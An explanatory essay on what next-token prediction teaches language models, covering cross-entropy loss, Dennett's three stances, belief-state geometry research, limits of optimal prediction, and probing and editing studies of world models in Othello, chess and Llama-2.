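# What next-token prediction teaches a language model, and when its training objective explains what it does

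## What are next-token prediction and the three stances?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Next-token prediction is the first and longest stage of its training, in which engineers adjust the network on an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to whatever actually comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude began this way, and people often start from that fact when they try to explain what these systems do. People disagree about how much it explains, partly because they disagree about the networks and partly because they disagree about what counts as a good explanation. To address the question of what counts as a good explanation, several writers on AI have borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances", or strategies, for predicting and explaining a thing's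 behavior.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

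Training requires a measure of how bad a prediction was. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which compares the model's distribution with the correct one. In training, the text itself supplies the correct next token, so the correct distribution puts probability 1 on that token and 0 on all the others, and the formula shrinks to a single term:

loss = −log₂ p(true next token)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the text continues with "all" and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits. At 0.5 it is 1 bit, and at 1 it is zero. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so the loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. The loss at that position doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other tokens, or on whether the text is true or useful.

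The total loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, it gave the pair a probability of 0.125, and the total loss is −log₂ 0.125, or 3 bits. A low total loss therefore means that the model gave the whole text a high probability. Researchers often report the average loss per token as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits. An average of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

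The model's computation depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss over a batch of text, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch. During training, the model receives the true preceding tokens even where its own guess was wrong, which is called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model later generates text, it continues from its own earlier output instead.

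### Inside the network

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the Transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. For each token in the input, it keeps a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer adds to this list, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention and feedforward components. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe attention as moving information from one token's stream into another's, whereas the feedforward layer works on one token at a time. In a language model of this type, attention can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. For example, a model should continue "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia". The prediction comes from the stream at "is", but that word alone gives no hint of Woolf, so attention has to bring in what the network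 computed at the title. After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They carry no labels, so researchers often use a probe to find out what information they contain. They run the model on many inputs for which they already know some property, such as whether a review is positive or negative, record the activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier or regression to predict that property from them. Then they test the probe on inputs not used in training. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can recover, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers usually have to change the activations and see whether the output changes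 accordingly.

### Base models and further training

A base model is a language model that has been trained only on next-token prediction over a large corpus. By continuing text, it can perform many tasks that do not look like continuation. For example, given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a cue that an answer comes next, a good base model gives high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". Including examples of a task in the prompt can also improve the model's performance on that task without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

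The assistants that most people use have had further training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in two stages. In instruction tuning, engineers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, so the model is still learning to predict tokens. Preference alignment changes the objective. Each training example is a context with two possible continuations, one that labellers (usually human) accepted and one that they rejected. For a question on how to embezzle money, the accepted continuation begins by pointing out that embezzlement is a felony, and the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports. Reinforcement learning, or another method based on reward, then makes the accepted kind of continuation more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers.

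The difference between a base model and a chat assistant matters for any argument that begins "it was trained to predict the next token". That statement fully describes a base model's training objective, but it covers only the first stage of a chat assistant's training. An assistant's habits may come from a later stage, so an experiment on an assistant cannot by itself show what next-token prediction produces.

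### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances through a chess-playing computer whose next move an opponent wants to predict.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could predict the chess computer's reply by tracing the input energies through its circuits, but there are far too many variables, and Dennett thought the attempt pointless. The physical stance is useful mainly when something has broken down. For example, one can predict that an unplugged computer will not make a move without knowing any chess.

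From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Someone who knows the chess program can follow its instructions and arrive at the move. The prediction assumes that each part of the system performs its function. Depending on the level of description, the parts may be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or components that generate strategies and test their consequences. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, later included in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance covers only designed behaviour, so one has to go back to physics to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

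The third strategy, the intentional stance, is used when the design is too complicated to follow. Dennett held that the best chess computers were already too complicated by 1971, even for their own designers. An opponent could still predict such a machine's moves fairly well by treating it as a rational player. The opponent assumes that it has the goal of winning and information about the board, works out the most reasonable move, and expects that move. For example, one might say that the computer will not take the knight because it knows that it would later lose its rook. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so the prediction fails if a weakness in the program leads to a foolish move.

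Dennett wrote that the calculation comes out the same whether we call what we ascribe to the computer beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". He did not first ask whether the computer really has beliefs. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can switch between them. The intentional stance suits the computer's opponent, the design stance suits an engineer who wants to improve it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. But Dennett wrote in the later essay that whether a stance succeeds once someone adopts it is perfectly objective, and he based his test for being a believer on that success.

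### What "design" means for a trained network

Of the three, the design stance looks the most natural for a language model, since engineers made it for a purpose. But Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found that Dennett wavers between two versions of this stance in his writing. The weaker version, which they named the teleological design stance, assumes only that a thing has a purpose and that its parts have functions. The stronger version, the intentional designer stance, adds an agent who gave the thing its purpose and the parts their functions, so anyone who adopts it also takes the intentional stance towards the designer.

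Engineers use both. When they say that the function of a buzzer is to make a sound, they refer to what its designer meant it to do. But if investigators trace a gas tank explosion to a spark from an electrical switch, they may report that the switch functioned as a detonator, although nobody designed it to be one. Vermaas and colleagues take this as a functional description that involves no designer.

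With most technology the ambiguity does little harm, because the engineers who chose the purpose also chose the parts. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay, points out that programmers typically understand their software by what they designed it to execute. The engineers of a trained network choose its objective, data and architecture, but gradient descent sets the weights, so the engineers do not choose the mechanism by which the finished model predicts. They have no specification that describes what a particular attention component does.

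She has the weights and could in principle work through the arithmetic by hand, but that would be closer to tracing the currents in the chess computer than to taking the design stance. Dennett did count following a program's instructions as a design-stance prediction, but he added that a diagram is a design only if it includes information about the functions of the elements it shows, and a table of billions of weights includes none. She would have to discover the functions by investigation, much as physiologists worked out what hearts and kidneys do. Dennett held that those organs also behave predictably from the design stance, and in 1971 he had already written of functions "intended or observed".

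Language models have two kinds of design-stance explanation, and one can hold without the other. An explanation from the objective cites only what engineers trained the whole model to do. A functional explanation of a part cites what a component found inside the trained model does for the rest of the model.

GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, illustrates the difference. It can copy an item from a list in its prompt. The training objective explains this ability, because texts often repeat earlier items and a model that copies them correctly has a lower loss. But the objective gives no particular reason to expect that the model's success will depend on the order of the items, which it does. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how layers in such models communicate, offers a reason. Earlier layers write information into small regions of the residual stream, and later layers read it. One such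 region in GPT-2 has only three dimensions and indexes items by their position in a list. When it has to index many items, the model has trouble copying the right one. No engineer chose the number of dimensions, and nobody could have worked it out from the training objective.

One advantage of the explanation from the objective is that it gives us a reason to expect a model to keep predicting well. Vermaas and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan that an organism might acquire perfectly rational dispositions by accident, but that if we knew this, we would be foolish to count on it to behave rationally in future. A history of design or selection would give us a reason to expect rational behavior. Similarly, training lowered the loss on billions of sentences, which is a reason to expect good predictions on new sentences of a similar kind, even if we haven't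 looked inside the network. It is much less clear how far this reason extends to text unlike the training data.

### "GPT is just a text predictor"

The LessWrong post *making the stance explicit* applies Dennett's scheme to this familiar sentence. It accepts the sentence as correct from the design stance, because engineers made GPT to predict the next token of a text. (A footnote excludes chat models, whose training included more than prediction.) But the word "just" adds the claim that we should understand GPT only in this way and need not be curious about other explanations, and that doesn't follow from what GPT was designed to do. The added claim would do no harm for a thermometer, because the instrument's function explains its reading and we learn nothing more by supposing that it wants to track the temperature. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on what other explanations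 turn out to predict.

The post also warns against the opposite mistake. Researchers who train a system by reinforcement learning sometimes speak as if its goal were to obtain reward. That may be true of a given system, but it is a claim from the intentional stance, and it does not follow from the fact that training favoured behaviour with high reward. The system might have a different goal, or none. By the same reasoning, next-token training does not show that a base model wants to predict well. According to the post, one could describe the model that way, but doing so adds nothing to the design stance.

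This author reports gaining little from modelling base models as having goals, but a lot from modelling them as having beliefs. In Dennett's account, however, we work out what a system believes partly from what it wants, and what it wants partly from what it believes, so it is not obvious that we can attribute beliefs to a model without also attributing goals.

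## What would a perfect next-token predictor have to know?

A model that predicted the next token perfectly would assign the right probability to every whole text, even though the cross-entropy loss scores one token at a time. This follows from elementary probability and holds for any kind of network.

### From single tokens to whole texts

By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end:

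P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model's own token probabilities multiply in the same way. Call their product Q, and let P be the text's true probability in the source of the training data. The model's loss on the text is −log₂ Q, which we can rewrite as −log₂ P + log₂(P/Q). Averaging over texts drawn from the source gives

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, which is the expected loss of a model that predicts P exactly. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss, in bits, that results when the model's distribution Q differs from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence.

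Suppose a source produces two-letter texts, AA half the time and BB the other half. Its entropy is 1 bit per text. A model that gives A and B equal probability at both positions has a loss of 2 bits, so its divergence is 1 bit. The model has the right frequency for each letter, but to remove the extra bit of loss, it has to learn that the second letter repeats the first.

A model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives each token its exact probability after every context that can occur. If a context never occurs in the source, the loss doesn't constrain what the model predicts after it. P describes the texts people write, including their mistakes, so a perfect model of P would make those mistakes as often as people do.

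### Belief states

A predictor can know P exactly without a list of all possible texts. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) work out what a transformer might track instead. They use computational mechanics, which researchers developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They treat the source as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. A hidden Markov model can represent any source of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states.

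An observer who knows how the machine works, but sees only the tokens, still has to infer which state it is in. The best summary of the evidence is a probability for each hidden state. This is the observer's belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about psychology. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state η into a new one, η′:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of states, the probability that a machine in one state emits x and moves to the other. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

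The Zero-One-Random process is simple enough to work through by hand. It repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. We can name its hidden states Zero, One and Random, after what it emits next, and write an observer's beliefs as the probabilities of those states, in that order. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Suppose the first token is 1. Either the machine started in One and emitted a 1, which has probability 1/3 and leaves it in Random, or it started in Random and emitted a 1, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and leaves it in Zero. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3) over Zero, One and Random. Suppose the next token is 0. Zero always emits a 0 and leads to One, which contributes 1/3. Random emits a 0 half the time and leads to Zero, which contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Dividing by the total of 2/3 gives the belief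 (1/2, 1/2, 0) after "10".

If the observer sees "01" instead, they know exactly which state the machine is in. After the 0, the machine must be in Zero or One. Of those two, only One can emit a 1, so the machine is now in Random.

| Tokens seen | Belief (Zero, One, Random) | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1 with probability 2/3 |
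| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | certainly 1 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | certainly 0 |

The prediction for the next token is the same in all three rows, but the beliefs differ and lead to different predictions one token later. A predictor that remembered only "50/50" would get those later predictions wrong. So although the loss scores only the next token, a predictor with limited memory has to keep whatever will help it predict later ones.

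This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps everything it retains in a single hidden state. It is weaker for a transformer, which can use attention to look back at earlier tokens and recompute the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis that transformers represent belief states.

### Looking for belief states in trained networks

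Shai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, only to predict the next token, on data from processes whose belief states they could calculate. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. They fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and recovered the fractal, which became sharper during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle.

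However, in Mess3 the belief state can be calculated from the next-token probabilities with a linear formula, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. A network that represented only its next prediction would therefore pass the same test.

Random-Random-XOR, or RRXOR, does separate beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of these states with the distances between the true beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With distances between next-token probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore represented contexts differently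 even when they called for the same immediate prediction. The researchers could recover the beliefs only from all the layers together, which fits the theory because the final layer needs only information relevant to the next token.

A probe can also decode belief states accurately from a network that hasn't learned them. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on four-state processes and used probes to decode the belief states with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But a probe on an untrained network of the same design did about as well, as did one given only the last four tokens. A random network still passes on information about recent tokens, and if those tokens nearly determine the belief state, the probe can compute it from them. The RRXOR comparison is harder to explain this way because it concerns how the network arranges its representations, but it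 doesn't show that the network uses them.

To test whether a model uses such beliefs to make its predictions, researchers have to intervene on them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on the joint output of two automata that respond to each other. They found the model's beliefs about each automaton in a separate part of the residual stream. When they replaced one of these beliefs with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief. This kind of control did not work for every process they tried.

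Each of these networks was trained on a single process, but a text corpus mixes many. To predict such a mixture, a model has to infer from the context both which process is producing the text and what state that process is in. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-context learning is a predictable result of next-token training, because a model that uses the context to narrow down the process has a lower loss.

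Balcells and colleagues tested the idea on six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study, and filled each prompt with 20,000 letters generated by one of them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the fit was better than next-token probabilities alone could explain. Inserting a different belief into the later layers shifted the output towards the matching prediction, but inserting a random one did not. The language models still fell short of the optimum, and the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as an exact predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The researchers chose processes that such language models predict well and did not compare base models with further-trained ones,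 so the study cannot isolate the contribution of next-token training.

### What a low loss guarantees about longer passages

No real model reaches zero divergence, but Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result about models whose loss is as low as a network of a given size can make it. They imagine a tester, or "distinguisher", a program that reads the beginning of a real document and the k tokens that follow, then outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if it finds a grammatical error. The tester's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 when a model wrote the k tokens than when they come from the real document, averaged over all positions.

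To apply the theorem, we choose k, a tolerance ε, and limits on the tester's size and running time. Cao and Vempala show that, with probability at least 0.9, minimizing next-token loss at two network sizes produces a model against which no tester within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The network's size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the tester's size, and does not depend on document length.

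The proof uses a successful tester to improve the model. If a tester has advantage a, then making the continuations it flags less probable lowers the average loss per token by at least a²/4k (in units based on natural logarithms). A slightly larger network can compute this corrected model. So if training a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, engineers can conclude that no tester with an advantage of ε exists for the smaller one, without knowing what such a tester would look for. Since the loss can't fall below the entropy, improvements of that size must become rare, and at a starting size chosen at random, the next increase in size will probably lower the loss only a little.

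The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The networks are recurrent ones, not transformers.
- Training finds the lowest loss available at each size, which gradient descent may not do.
- The loss is the expected loss on the true distribution, whereas engineers have only a finite sample of text.
- The beginnings come from real documents, so the theorem does not cover prompts unlike the training data.

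The network also needs time to compute. Cao and Vempala's bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially with k, which allows enough time to try every possible continuation of k tokens. A real language model has far less computation for each token, and for some texts this makes a large difference to how well it can predict.

### Can a text be harder to predict than to write?

Cao and Vempala give the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its writer can pick two primes and multiply them, which is easy even for very large numbers. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which researchers generally assume is intractable if the primes are large enough.

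Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used a similar list of prime products to argue more broadly that predicting the next word of all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. This is because the writers had information that the predictor lacks. For example, someone reporting the result of an experiment only has to look at it, but a predictor has to work out what the result is likely to be.

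Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a related claim in a podcast interview the month before. Shai and colleagues quote him as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". They call this intuition natural but informal, and offer belief states as a way to make it precise.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a page titled *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*. Its example is a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. Predicting the answer requires predicting how the professor will understand the question and what physics they will apply. The page concludes that an AI able to predict a physicist's answer the first time it appears must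 be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that text carries enough information to recover the thinking behind it, since language is imprecise and writers make mistakes. If the transcript leaves open what the professor was thinking, a perfect predictor does not have to recover the actual thoughts. The best prediction spreads probability over several answers, and the remaining uncertainty is entropy, which no predictor could reduce given the same context. In the factoring example, however, the product determines the prime factors (if the smaller comes first), so the entropy of that part of the text is zero, and any loss there is divergence that more computation could remove.

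The argument establishes that predicting text can require more ability than its writers had. Sutskever's wording goes further than the mathematics, because "understanding" suggests more than assigning correct probabilities.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as the sequence of words in a corpus, cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, usually something outside language.

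They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with praise that would suit many inventions. Then the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller held that it could not give useful help.

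The theory of optimal prediction gives grounds to challenge this as a prediction about performance. If people on the cable had often discussed improvised weapons, sensible replies would be part of the distribution, and an octopus that gave them low probability would have a higher loss than necessary. The octopus in the story may fail because it has seen too little text, whereas a web-scale corpus contains a good deal about bears and sticks.

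Their point about meaning is harder to answer this way, and the theory of belief states even gives it some support. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token sequences. Prediction can reveal only structure that affects future tokens. The Zero-One-Random process might describe a faulty traffic light or a dance step, and a perfect predictor of its output would be the same in both cases. Experiments on models such as Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of board-game moves, can show whether a network's internal structure matches the board, but a match alone doesn't settle whether the network's states are about the board.

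Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies to the skeptics in two steps. He first rejects the inference that a model is blind to meaning because it was trained to predict missing words. Language models grew out of the hypothesis that a word's distribution across texts can represent its meaning. The vectors that networks learn from prediction have worked well on other tasks that depend on meaning, such as distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word, and Grindrod takes this as partial support for the hypothesis.

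Grindrod doubts that a language model has mental states with content, which is what most of the debate has been about. But he argues that the words it outputs can still be meaningful, because they belong to a language that already exists. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some speakers sustain the practice of using a name through their acquaintance with its bearer, and others can use the name because the practice exists. On this view, a model can use a name meaningfully even though it cannot be one of the speakers who sustain the practice.

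Grindrod's reply seems to me the better answer to the traffic-light problem, because the surrounding community supplies what the token sequences don't determine. This means giving up the claim that prediction alone produces meaning. Bender and Koller could accept much of the reply, since the octopus's messages are in English and the islander can read them whether or not the octopus understands them.

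### From the optimum to a trained network

Results derived from the optimum describe what a perfect predictor computes, but not how a network would compute it. Even the linear format that the probes rely on was found empirically. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

The architecture also makes exact updating difficult. Bayes' rule starts each update from the result of the last one, but attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this. Its attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, giving less weight to more distant tokens. The feedforward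 layer then transforms the result into something close to the correct beliefs.

A plain sum of corrections can fail on the Zero-One-Random process. After "01" the sum gives the right belief, (0, 0, 1), but after "10" it gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which is not a probability distribution. A later layer would have to correct it.

Networks also tend to learn some solutions over others for reasons the loss does not explain. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10 and lose no accuracy. The trained transformers used about 10. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that separate beliefs reduced accuracy, the networks still learned the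 separate version first and added dimensions later.

More training does not necessarily close the remaining gap. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, and the error in their decoded beliefs fell steadily, roughly as a power law. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error reached a minimum, rose and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact Bayesian beliefs for this process, so the network may have settled on a nearby representation it could express. This explanation is tentative because a simple mathematical version of it did not fit the measurements closely.

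The gap must be much larger for natural language. Shai and colleagues expect the exact belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it and discard some of the information. Which information it discards depends partly on how much each piece affects the average loss. Suppose that predicting one token in a billion requires factoring a large number, and that a model that can't factor has 10 bits of extra loss on each of those tokens. This adds 0.00000001 bits to its average loss per token, so training would do almost nothing to correct the error. A model can therefore come extremely close to the lowest possible loss without being able to factor anything, even though Yudkowsky's list of primes shows that perfect prediction would require factoring.

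## Do trained models represent the world behind their data?

Researchers studying how a trained network makes predictions often look for a world model, meaning that the network internally represents the situation its data describe and uses that representation to predict. Board games suit this search because the situation is just the position on the board, which a simple program can compute exactly from the list of moves.

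### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows only where players put their discs, so finding the legal moves requires working out the discs' current colours.

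In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The training data contained no boards, colours or rules, so the network had to learn even which squares are neighbours from the lists. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

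On new games, the version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorized its data, the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

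They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. The best one mislabelled 20.4% of the squares, compared with 26.7% for the best linear probe on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, mislabelled only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% at best on the untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a doubt about nonlinear probes, which is that the probe may have computed the board when the model didn't. The untrained network partly answers this doubt, because it shows that the probe could not work out the board from just any activations that carried traces of the moves. It was still unclear whether the rest of the network used the board.

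### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also used unedited information and partly restored the old colour. They did not change the list of moves.

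If a position has N legal moves, the network's N highest-ranked moves should be exactly those. The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move in the top N and each legal move missing from it as an error. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data led to these boards, so the network can't have stored the right answers for them.

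A successful edit is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it tests how the rest of the network uses the information. If later layers ignored these activations, changing them would have no effect. If later layers used them for something else, the edit might disturb the predictions, but it would be unlikely to produce the legal moves on the altered board. The result therefore supports a functional explanation of this part of the network, in which the activations record the state of a square and later layers use that record to select moves.

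In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler way to read the same network. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. These probes were 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black, white and empty were only 75% accurate.

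To see why the labels matter, suppose a quantity in the activations is high whenever the disc on D3 belongs to the player about to move. A high value then means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A linear probe for colour fails because it has to give the quantity the same weight on every turn. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining the quantity with information about whose turn it is. The network's format suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once we describe the discs as one's own and the opponent's.

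The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's colour by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked both sets of labels against stricter baselines. The linear black/white probe did no better than expected from information about where players had placed discs. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" covered 92% of the distance between the stricter baseline and a perfect score. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers have found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

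However, an edit shows only that the network uses a representation, and the network may have other ways to reach the same prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in this phase, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network has several mechanisms for choosing moves, only one of which uses the board representation.

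### Chess games between people

These methods had worked poorly on the Othello network that learned from human games. Networks may form robust board representations only from huge sets of random games, which would make Othello-GPT a bad guide to models trained on human text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that there had been too few human games. He trained transformers on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the number of human Othello games. He trained them only to predict the next character of each game's written record.

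His larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the piece on each square, if any, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To test editing, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. But the edit also affected other squares, making the pawns on them less distinct in the probe's output.

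The moves in human games also depend on the players' skill, and the chess model represented this as well. A probe could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen added a "skill vector" to the model's activations and had it play against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. The model's win rate rose from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started with 20 random moves.

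The training objective may explain this result. The chess model had learned to continue games as their players would, and random opening moves look like the work of weak players. Karvonen suggests that the model may have been predicting weak play, and that the vector shifted its predictions towards stronger play. If so, the model's win rate without the vector understated how well it could play. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several versions of Othello at once, reports that later work has found comparable records of the current state in other domains.

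### Places and dates in a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the base versions of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, encode the locations of real places. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. On places not used for fitting, the regression for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. For locations within New York City, the R² was only 0.36, which Gurnee and Tegmark attributed to the obscurity of most of those places. The same method predicted the years in which historical figures died with an R² of 0.84.

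This could happen even if the model had no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the regression could learn each country's position from the correct answers and put every city near the middle of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they fitted the regression. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The regression tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark regarded this as weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and noted that it might instead represent membership in a hierarchy of regions.

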